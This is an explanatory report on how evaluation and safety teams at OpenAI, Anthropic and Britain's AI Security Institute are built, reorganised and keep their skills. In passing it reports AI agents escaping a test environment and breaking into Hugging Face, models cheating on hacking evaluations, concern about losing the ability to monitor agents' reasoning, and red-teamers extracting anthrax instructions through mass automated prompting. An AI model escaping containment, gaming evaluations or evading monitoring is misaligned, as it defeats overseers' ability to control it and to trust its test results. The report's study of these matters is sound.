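# Building lasting evaluation and safety teams inside AI organisations and governments

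## What are evaluation and safety teams, and what would it mean for one to last?

Evaluation and safety teams are groups inside AI companies and governments that test AI models for dangerous abilities and work on making them safer. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have such teams, and Britain, the United States and at least seven other countries have set up government bodies for similar work, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in 2026. Britain's is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a government department, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The teams are young, and several have already changed their name, leader or place in the organisation. It is unclear how much of their skill survives such changes.

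### From a worry to a release decision

Testers begin work before they have access to the AI model. They start with a risk model, a step-by-step account of how somebody could use an AI system to cause a particular harm. For example, a criminal with little training might use one to break into a company's network. From this they work out which abilities would matter, and they write tasks to measure them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 post from the AI Security Institute, describes how staff write up the method and even a draft of the report before they connect to the model. They do this because release may be imminent by the time they get access, which leaves little time to argue about scoring.

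AISI arranged its tests in tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and writing up. If they turn up something surprising, staff spend another week or two trying by hand to draw out more of the model's abilities and examining individual successes and failures. The most worrying cases go to subject experts and can take several weeks. This stage may include a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. The institute called this scheme a work in progress. One weakness is that if the automated tests miss a danger, the later tests that might have found it won't be run.

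Much of the skill is in elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything a model can do. Testers reword their instructions, train the model further on similar tasks, or connect it to software tools. They need more access than an ordinary customer gets to do this. AISI asks companies for a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, and for regular conversations with the companies' own testers.

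A test of hacking ability is one example of what an evaluation team produces. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One set of tasks was capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

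Evaluators then have to interpret the scores, which could easily mislead a reader who saw nothing else. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but would not say whether it could break into well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part that used ordinary office computers, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

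What happens next depends on who makes the decision. Inside companies, the usual approach is to set a threshold in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, describes an emerging consensus among its members on which hacking abilities should count as thresholds, how to test for them, and how to reduce the risk once a model reaches one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) proposes a more demanding approach, in which the developer makes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. The simplest such argument is that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A developer whose model scored like Mythos Preview would find that hard to argue, and would have to base the case on safeguards or on restricting who can use the model. AISI has no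 regulatory power, but it can inform the company, brief ministers and publish advice, which in this case was mostly to install security updates and control access properly.

### Who does which kind of work

Evaluation overlaps with three other kinds of work. Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave, as an attacker would. The reporter whose article appeared in The Indian Express watched four AISI experts try to get anthrax instructions out of a chatbot, which refused at first but complied after they sent it thousands of automated prompts. Safeguards work is building and strengthening the refusals, filters and monitors that such attacks are meant to defeat. Alignment research studies how reliably AI systems behave as their developers intend, and how to make them more reliable.

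A company team can do all four, because the company can change its own model. A government team mostly evaluates and red-teams. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' safeguards and tells them what it finds, and the company then tries to fix the faults and reports back. This appears to do some good, though nobody can separate its effect from that of the companies' own efforts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart in the expert effort needed to get past their safeguards on certain kinds of request. Testers still found weaknesses in every system they tested. The division of labour is loose, since AISI also does alignment research and funds more of it through grants.

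Any of these teams needs evaluation capacity: the people, tools, computing power, model access and authority that an organisation needs to run evaluations and have them acted on. The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority use of public supercomputers, and access to leading models before release. On most of this list it is well supplied. Authority is the exception, since the decision to release belongs to the company's core team, the people who train, build or ship the models. (In government, "core team" will mean the people who make the decisions that evaluations are supposed to inform.)

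### Three tests of lasting

It is possible to mean quite different things by saying that a team has lasted:

1. The unit still exists. It has staff, a budget and somebody in charge, under whatever name.
2. The skill still exists somewhere in the organisation. People there can build a sound test for a new model and read the result correctly.
3. The findings still affect decisions. A bad result can delay a release, change a safeguard or alter the advice a government gives.

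A hypothetical company has a six-person team that tests its models for hacking ability. The two people who are best at elicitation leave for a competitor, and the company fills both posts within a month. The release committee still reads the team's report before every launch, but the new staff run the old tasks with the old instructions. The next model scores far below what it can do, and the committee approves it because of the low score. The team still exists and has kept its influence, but it has lost the skill it needs to test well. Here its influence makes matters worse, because people act on the misleading score.

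Suppose instead that the company had dissolved the team and moved all six testers into the group that trains the models, where they carried on testing. The company would still have their skills, but their new manager, who has a launch date to meet, would determine whether their findings still influenced decisions.

Outsiders can usually check whether a team exists, because companies and governments announce new teams and journalists report departures. A team's skill and influence are much harder to judge from outside. News that a company has closed a team is therefore weaker evidence of lost ability than it seems, and a team's continued existence is weak evidence that the ability remains.

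### Where an organisation keeps its know-how

If a team's skill can outlive the team, it must be stored somewhere. Argote (2011), in *Organizational learning research*, holds that an organisation has learned something only if other members could still access the knowledge after the person who acquired it left. She lists tools, routines, social networks and shared knowledge of who knows what as places where knowledge can be stored. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, add written records such as files and rule books. For an evaluation team, the relevant places are people, tools, written records, routines and knowledge of who knows what. These ideas come from studies of organisations in general, and the balance between the five is likely to differ in AI work, where so much of the job is software.

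Tools are probably the most durable of the five. AISI released Inspect, its software for writing and running evaluations, to the public in 2024. Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates models, tried it for three months and then retired its own system. Yet a test also needs somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to log every call to a model, and a lot of computing power. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, calls much of this supporting work "invisible, rarely documented", and says that every team attempting serious evaluation builds it from scratch. The playbook is an attempt to write that knowledge down. Levitt and March argue convincingly that much knowledge goes unrecorded because writing it down takes time.

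Routines are recurring ways of working, such as AISI's habit of drafting the report before the test. They depend little on who carries them out, so they can survive considerable staff turnover. But Levitt and March note that organisations lose routines when too many newcomers arrive at once, and struggle to revive ones they have not used for some time.

Tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have not written down and often cannot write down fully, is harder to deal with. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, says it can pass from one scientist to another through personal contact. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, he gives an example from his research on a type of laser. People who tried to build one from published articles always failed. One wire had to be short, which they could not tell from a circuit diagram.

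His sapphire case is closer to AI evaluation because it concerns a measurement. For about 20 years, a Moscow group reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals died away extremely slowly. Other laboratories, including Caltech, Stanford and Glasgow, could reach only about an eighth of the highest Russian figure. The Glasgow group got a comparable result in 1999, after a week in Moscow and two week-long visits from a Moscow scientist. Its leader said they had mostly learned patience. They used to accept a reading once several runs agreed, but their visitor would keep making tiny changes for days.

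Elicitation is similar. The AI Security Institute describes it as "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often carry over poorly from one model to another. In both fields, a clumsy measurement tends to come out too low, because a badly prepared suspension drains energy from the crystal and poor instructions make the model fail. Testers therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or they tested it badly. Scores can also come out too high, for instance when testers tune their instructions on the same tasks they later score. Both of Collins's examples come from physics laboratories, so we can't infer from them how much of AI testing depends on tacit knowledge. The sapphire case does show that competent people who have the published method can still get a measurement wrong for years.

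Transactive memory is a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. *Transactive Memory Systems* (Argote and Ren, 2012) illustrates it with a market research team of three, in which one member handles sampling and data analysis, another writes the questions, and the third runs the survey. If the question writer moves to another team, her new colleagues may expect her to do the sampling as well. That would make her less useful, even though she writes questions as well as before. In an evaluation team, the equivalent might be knowing which colleague can tell whether a strange score comes from the model or from a broken test environment.

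This kind of memory is about particular people, so departures damage it more than they damage routines. Argote and Ren also cite a simulation in which it was more valuable when problems kept changing and old knowledge went out of date. If that holds for AI testing, evaluation teams depend most on the knowledge they can most easily lose. It may not hold, since much of the other evidence comes from pairs and small groups doing work such as product assembly, consulting and software development.

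### Why AI testing is a hard case

Problems in this field keep changing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) rates its hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need for them. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a tight cap on how much text it could process. These estimates are rough because only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and the team had no tasks hard enough for the newest models. Findings also went out of date quickly. In April the institute had reported that Mythos Preview could not finish the industrial simulation, but by May a later version of the same model had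 finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

A lasting team needs to keep its ability to make new tests and to notice new ways in which a test can go wrong. Tests preserved perfectly from 2024 would be of very little use, and a team might even be worse off for keeping them. Levitt and March describe a "competency trap", in which an organisation keeps using an inferior procedure because it has become good at it, and never gets enough practice with the better one. Tests can also go wrong in new ways. In July 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating can make a score overstate what a model can do, so testers have to read how the model reached its answer.

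The people who can do this work are in demand at the companies whose models they test. The Indian Express reports that AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Governments also recruit from AI companies, and the institute's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI. When a government tester joins an AI company, the field doesn't lose their skills and the company's own testing may improve, but the government has one fewer person who can check the company's claims about its models.

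## How have AI companies organised their safety and evaluation teams?

AI companies have often moved safety staff between units. OpenAI closed three safety units between May 2024 and February 2026, then merged its remaining safety teams with its research division in July 2026. A newspaper reported that it closed a fourth unit at the end of that month, which OpenAI disputes. Some staff left after these changes, and others continued similar work elsewhere in the company.

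### Superalignment, 2023 to May 2024

Dave Willner, the head of OpenAI's trust and safety division, stepped down in July 2023. The company gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relays reporting by The Information. Safety Systems would handle the safe release of models, Preparedness would assess new models for dangers, and Superalignment would work out how to align AI smarter than people.

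OpenAI's Superalignment research team had four years to solve its research problem. About 20 people worked on the team in late 2023, according to an estimate in *OpenAI Exodus* drawn from an interview with Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the company's computing power over that period, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, a Romanian article that draws on CNBC.

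The team lasted less than a year. One member, William Saunders, resigned in February 2024. In April OpenAI reportedly dismissed two more, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over an alleged leak (Transformer, *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*). Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, announced in mid-May that they were leaving, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Leike, by contrast, said that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI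 safety*).

Leike also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised 20%, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, which is written by a freelance journalist. If that is right, Superalignment lacked an important part of its capacity well before it lost its leaders, which a list of its staff would not have shown.

It is only partly clear what happened to the team's members. OpenAI said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, confirmed in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. He is a critic of the company, which makes his confirmation more credible. But the same article names eight people concerned with the long-term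 risks of AI who had left by late August. One was John Schulman, a cofounder who led OpenAI's alignment work. He went to Anthropic and, six months later, to a startup, Thinking Machines.

Of OpenAI's three closures, this one has the best evidence of lost skill, since both leaders and several researchers left the company. Their skill was in alignment research, though, and much of it presumably remained useful at other companies.

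### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, 2024 to February 2026

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for AGI. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes the team's job as thinking about policies to help both the company and society. Brundage resigned in October 2024 after six years at OpenAI, and the company closed the team.

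Brundage's farewell message, which The Obsolete Newsletter published in full, describes how his team's staff and projects would be reassigned within OpenAI. An economic research group that had recently belonged to the team would move under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other staff would join various teams. Brundage was also working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team. He said he was leaving for more independence and more freedom to publish, and that OpenAI had offered to support his later work. He also wrote that no leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

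A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage, and whose work included tests for dangerous abilities, left soon after the handover. The researcher told colleagues that the team's closure was one of the reasons.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024. By February 2026 the company had disbanded it and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A spokesperson said the staff would do similar work in their new roles (Çıtak, 2026). Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned in July after nine years at the company.

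Any project that went from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment was therefore reassigned twice in about sixteen months. Work can easily lapse in such moves without anyone deciding to stop it, for instance because the new manager has other priorities. We don't know whether that happened here. A spokesperson's assurance in the week of the announcement is weak evidence about what the seven employees were doing by the summer.

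Neither team's main job was to test models, so their closure is better evidence about OpenAI's policy work than about its evaluations. Platformer's description suggests that Mission Alignment's job was to promote the company's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone, so Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* is probably wrong to treat the team as the apparent successor to Superalignment.

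### The merger of safety and research, July 2026

Safety Systems has lasted longer than either and matters more for evaluation. It handles evaluations, red-teaming, safeguards and deployment decisions, according to *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (程, 2026). Its first known change of leader came in 2024, when Lilian Weng left to help found Thinking Machines. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, took over.

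In July 2026 Heidecke told staff that he was leaving too. Zeff, who broke the story in Wired, had seen a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, would become vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, would temporarily run Safety Systems under her. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) points out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

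Chen's explanation was that OpenAI was training models more often and had much less time between releases, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He also told Wired that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This is a reasonable aim, but putting evaluators so close to the people who build the models has drawbacks as well as benefits. One consequence is that Glaese now answers for both the progress of OpenAI's research and its safety. When the two conflict, she is the first person who has to choose between them, and she has a stake in both. Her background in alignment may make this less worrying.

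Another experienced safety manager, Sandhini Agarwal, left OpenAI at about the same time, in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). In 2025 she chaired the Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that oversees how OpenAI handles dangerous abilities in its models.

Gizmodo's charitable reading of all this is that the industry is immature, and the points at which a company needs safety work may keep moving as it learns how to build its products. The article also notes that there is no direct evidence for the uncharitable reading of Heidecke's exit, that OpenAI is cutting safety procedures to release products faster. The published facts don't settle the question, and both readings could be partly right.

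### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

The Preparedness unit is OpenAI's closest equivalent to the evaluation teams described earlier. OpenAI set it up in 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its most capable models, including help with hacking and biological weapons. The company's public Preparedness Framework sets out which abilities it must test for and what it must do if a model has them.

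The team changed leaders often. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, ran it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. By April 2025 Candela had stepped down and become, in his own words, an intern on a team that applies AI to healthcare. OpenAI announced neither change at the time, according to the newsletter Obsolete. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness.

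The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Shortly before, the company had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relied on the newspaper's report, adds that nobody seemed to have lost a job. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people in charge of biological risks and of hacking. Scandinaro had stayed at OpenAI to study the implications of AI that improves itself. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, as saying that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

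OpenAI then denied the report. A spokesperson told both TNW and ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, its head of safety. TNW added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

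In both accounts, senior specialists now lead the work on each kind of risk, and that work continues. The accounts differ on whether these specialists still form a team. OpenAI's statement does not name a head of preparedness or describe a unit that the specialists share, so it leaves the question open.

It would be more useful to know who the specialists report to. TNW understands them to work in the teams that ship the products, but OpenAI says they report to the head of safety. The "existing teams" in the newspaper's report could simply be other safety teams. If the specialists work in product teams, a product manager might be able to overrule a worrying test result without anyone else hearing of it. If they report to the head of safety, the result would at least reach Jain before anyone weighed it against a launch date.

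The change may also have been smaller than the headlines suggest. When Candela left in 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had already spread preparedness work across several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group had taken over all the governance. Its leaders were to serve for one year each, to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh perspectives. This is one of the few signs that OpenAI has explicitly considered how to keep knowledge when leaders change. Scandinaro's appointment might have reunited the work for a few months, but it is hard to tell from outside.

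There is some better evidence that the testing survived. In early August, days after the reported closure, OpenAI slowed down its next model because it had found that the model's hacking abilities reached a critical threshold. It counts in OpenAI's favour that the tests were run and that someone with authority acted on the results. But this is a single case, and it came so soon after the change that the old structure's people and habits would still have been largely in place. A similar decision in 2027 would be stronger evidence that the testing had lasted.

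A safety team's duties can shrink without any change to the organisation chart. OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was mostly glad to see the update, but pointed out that the company had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models that it had trained further in risky subjects such as bioengineering. Without such training, testers are more likely to underestimate what a model can do. A week earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had cut its time for safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson disputed that description and said the company's safety practices were still rigorous.

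### Departures and dismissals, autumn 2026

OpenAI lost more safety staff in the autumn. David Robinson, who left in late September, ran the team that writes its system cards, the long public documents that describe how OpenAI tested a new model and what risks remain. Some reports overstated his seniority. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* calls him the leader of Safety Systems, but 程 describes a narrower post, head of safety transparency within that group. He was still an important person to lose, because he had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, and was the main drafter of the second Preparedness Framework. When he left, OpenAI had not named a successor.

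In an essay in The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that OpenAI's culture was broken. He mainly argued that the company finds problems by releasing products and then improves its safeguards, which guarantees occasional failures, and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson's successor can still read the framework and the system cards, but these are less likely to contain the reasoning behind them, such as which risks the drafters argued over and why they chose one threshold over another.

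At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think, as Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported.

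Outsiders can't settle the dispute over OpenAI's firing of safety researchers. In an open letter, the researchers denied leaking to the press and said they had dealt with outside organisations in coordination with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI's research leaders said that an investigation had uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but they did not say what it was.

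Whoever is right, OpenAI lost a person who knew the investigation in detail and knew whom to ask at METR. The letter also expresses a fear that the dismissals would make former colleagues at the company afraid to speak. Evaluators who are afraid to discuss a strange result with outside experts will probably take longer to understand it. OpenAI rejects the premise and says that critical debates about safety happen there every day.

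### Counting the people who stayed

Three published counts give some idea of how many of OpenAI's safety staff left. All of them cover periods before 2025.

| Group | At the start | Still at OpenAI | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff working on AGI safety | About 30 | About 16 in August 2024 | Kokotajlo's estimate, in Goldman |
| Contributors to a December 2023 post on Superalignment grants | 10 | 3 in May 2024 | Transformer, from the names on the post, without administrative and communications staff |
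| OpenAI authors of four papers from 2019 and 2020 | 29 | 5 in October 2024 | The Obsolete Newsletter, from the lists of authors, some of whom may appear twice |

These numbers are only a rough guide. Kokotajlo gave his estimate from memory and had to decide who counted as working on AGI safety. The Obsolete Newsletter later repeated his estimate as "more than half", although 14 out of 30 is slightly less than half. The ten contributors to the grants post included the company's heads of social impact and nonprofit initiatives, who were not safety researchers in the usual sense. Brundage co-authored all four papers, so they over-represent people who worked on policy with him.

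The counts also leave out everyone who joined. A team that loses 14 people and hires 20 is larger than before, though it might be worse at its job for a while. The counts don't compare safety staff with the rest of the company either. Losing 24 of 29 authors over four or five years means losing about a third of the remaining group each year. We would need to know how many of OpenAI's other researchers left in the same years before concluding that safety staff were unusually likely to leave.

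Robinson, a safety employee who resigned from OpenAI, wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). This is partly the result of growth. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 a year later, so even if nobody had left, more than half of the staff would have been there for less than a year. Rapid growth is difficult for an evaluation team because newcomers have few experienced colleagues to learn from.

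Only OpenAI has the most useful facts, such as how many people in each team run evaluations, how much computing power they get, and how many of the staff it reassigned are still doing the same kind of work a year later. The 2025 framework describes the role of the Safety Advisory Group but does not identify its members. Employees may not know much more. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalised that it was never clear what OpenAI had promised, whether it had done it, or who was responsible.

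### Anthropic and the other companies

OpenAI's history doesn't show how well its competitors have kept their teams together. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded one competitor, Anthropic, in 2021, reportedly after a dispute over safety, although Anthropic contests parts of that account. Both still run the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed in October to sell shares to the public, lists them as chief executive and president. However, stable leadership does not guarantee stable teams. Altman has led OpenAI through all the changes described above, apart from a few days in November 2023.

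Anthropic has gained safety staff from OpenAI and lost some to it. Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and stayed for about six months. Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports that Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how its models should treat users in distress, also joined Anthropic. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Such moves can spread good methods between companies, but the person who moves leaves behind the colleagues, tools and test results they relied on.

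How much a resignation affects a company's evaluation work depends on which team the person leaves. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*. His departure therefore probably had little immediate effect on Anthropic's ability to evaluate models. It is better evidence about morale, particularly as the company's alignment science lead publicly agreed with him.

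Anthropic's founders have ultimate authority over its safety work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders will largely control the company through a special share and can, together with the employees, overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is supposed to take over once enough founders have left, and he thinks it looks capable of governing a company but not specialised in AI safety. If so, the influence of Anthropic's evaluators may depend heavily on a few people who take evaluation seriously, and could weaken when those people leave.

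For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, indirect evidence is especially easy to misread. In mid-April 2025, Google had still not published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model available. Google's evaluators might have been too few or too rushed, or they might equally have finished their tests while somebody else held up the report. A lack of public resignations by safety leaders is just as ambiguous, because the company could have a contented safety team or hardly any team.

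OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it was finalising contracts with such assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a commitment to do the same even if its competitors don't. A reorganisation at the company wouldn't change who employs these evaluators, and they could remember what its previous safety team had found, but they would still need the company's permission to work there.

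## How did Britain build a government team that tests AI models?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began as a small taskforce in 2023 and had around 250 staff by spring 2026. The government funds it, so no AI company can close it or reassign its staff. But it needs the companies' permission to test their models, and for several weeks in autumn 2026 it was unclear whether it would keep its access to the newest American models.

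### From a taskforce to an institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. He later recalled, in a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, that they told him AI was developing at a pace that surprised even them. That summer his government set up what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic, sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest.

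The taskforce recruited well-known people first, which probably made later hiring easier because researchers care a lot about who their colleagues will be. In its first 11 weeks it signed up professors from Oxford and Cambridge and an advisory board of AI scientists and national security figures, according to a timeline from the AI Security Institute. By the end of October it had hired leaders from OpenAI and tripled the capacity of its research team.

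Sunak made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Hogarth and the advisory board stayed on, and the institute would study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humans losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. By February 2024, less than eight months after the taskforce began work, another 23 researchers had started and the institute was testing models before their release. In May it had over 30 technical staff and a new chief technology officer, Jade Leung. It also announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit people there.

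The technical staff have since grown to more than 100. A spring 2026 job advertisement from the AI Safety Institute, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, lists around 250 staff across the whole organisation. A few weeks later, the New York Times reported roughly 100 employees, presumably counting only technical staff. If so, well over half the staff do other work, such as policy, recruitment, finance and security.

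AISI was always a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) rather than a separate public body, so its director reported to senior officials there. This gave it easier access to ministers and to the intelligence services, with which it shares research that it does not publish. From August 2025 Leung split her time between AISI and Downing Street, where she was the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). A month later an official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became AISI's director. The drawback of being inside a ministry was that civil service rules on pay and hiring applied to AISI too.

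### Pay and hiring rules

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a civil service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". It tells applicants that the allowance is paid monthly with their salary and that they can spend it as they like. The total can reach £145,000 for people below the senior leadership. AISI advertised the job of running its recruitment, finance and security at £81,000 to £117,800, so a researcher can earn more than the manager who runs recruitment, which is probably rare in a ministry.

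AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary towards pensions, but nothing on the allowance. For someone with a base salary of £70,000 and an allowance of £75,000, AISI would pay about £20,000 a year towards their pension, compared with £42,000 if the whole £145,000 were base salary. The package may therefore suit people who plan to stay for a few years better than people who want a career in government.

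Hiring speed was the other problem. Departments normally have to fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition. But AI researchers often expect to go from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*. The commission enforces the competition rule, and the law lets it make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. AISI's ministry argued that it had to set up the team quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.

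In 2024 the commission tried out "class approvals" with AISI. A class approval covers a type of role, so AISI could hire a small number of people within agreed limits. In return, AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on how it used the exceptions. The commission was satisfied with the results, raised the ministry's quota and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts, so outsiders can see who got a job without open competition.

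This was a sensible bargain, but it does not obviously help AISI keep staff. The commission describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period", so staff hired this way may have to leave or compete for a permanent job when it ends. AISI's fast hiring also depends on a permission that the commission could narrow.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, while its other jobs follow the usual civil service restrictions. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, is American. Security clearance is harder to get, since the standard level usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every role needs clearance, but some new arrivals presumably can't work on the most sensitive projects for a while.

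In November 2026 AISI was advertising no technical jobs. The team may have been full, or hiring may have paused while managers decided how to spend new funding.

### The budget

AISI spends about £66 million a year. Mint reported that the government gave it £240 million in 2025, enough for just over three and a half years at that rate. The New York Times put the government's total backing at £360 million by May 2026. On 24 October, four days before the annual Budget, the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would cover nearly two years at the current rate, but its effect depends on how many years it has to last.

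This is generous for a government testing body; the American equivalent gets about $10 million a year. Funding for several years at a time also lets AISI plan research and offer longer contracts, which would be risky if ministers had to renew its budget every spring.

AISI also funds other people's research. By February 2026 its Alignment Project, which has outside partners, had raised £27 million and chosen 60 projects. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think AISI should avoid becoming a research funder. They regard its technical staff as its most critical asset and worry about overstretching them. This worry seems reasonable, because the people best able to judge the applications are also the ones who run the tests.

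### A new name, a narrower remit and a new department

In February 2025, the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI would work more closely with defence and cyber security agencies and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

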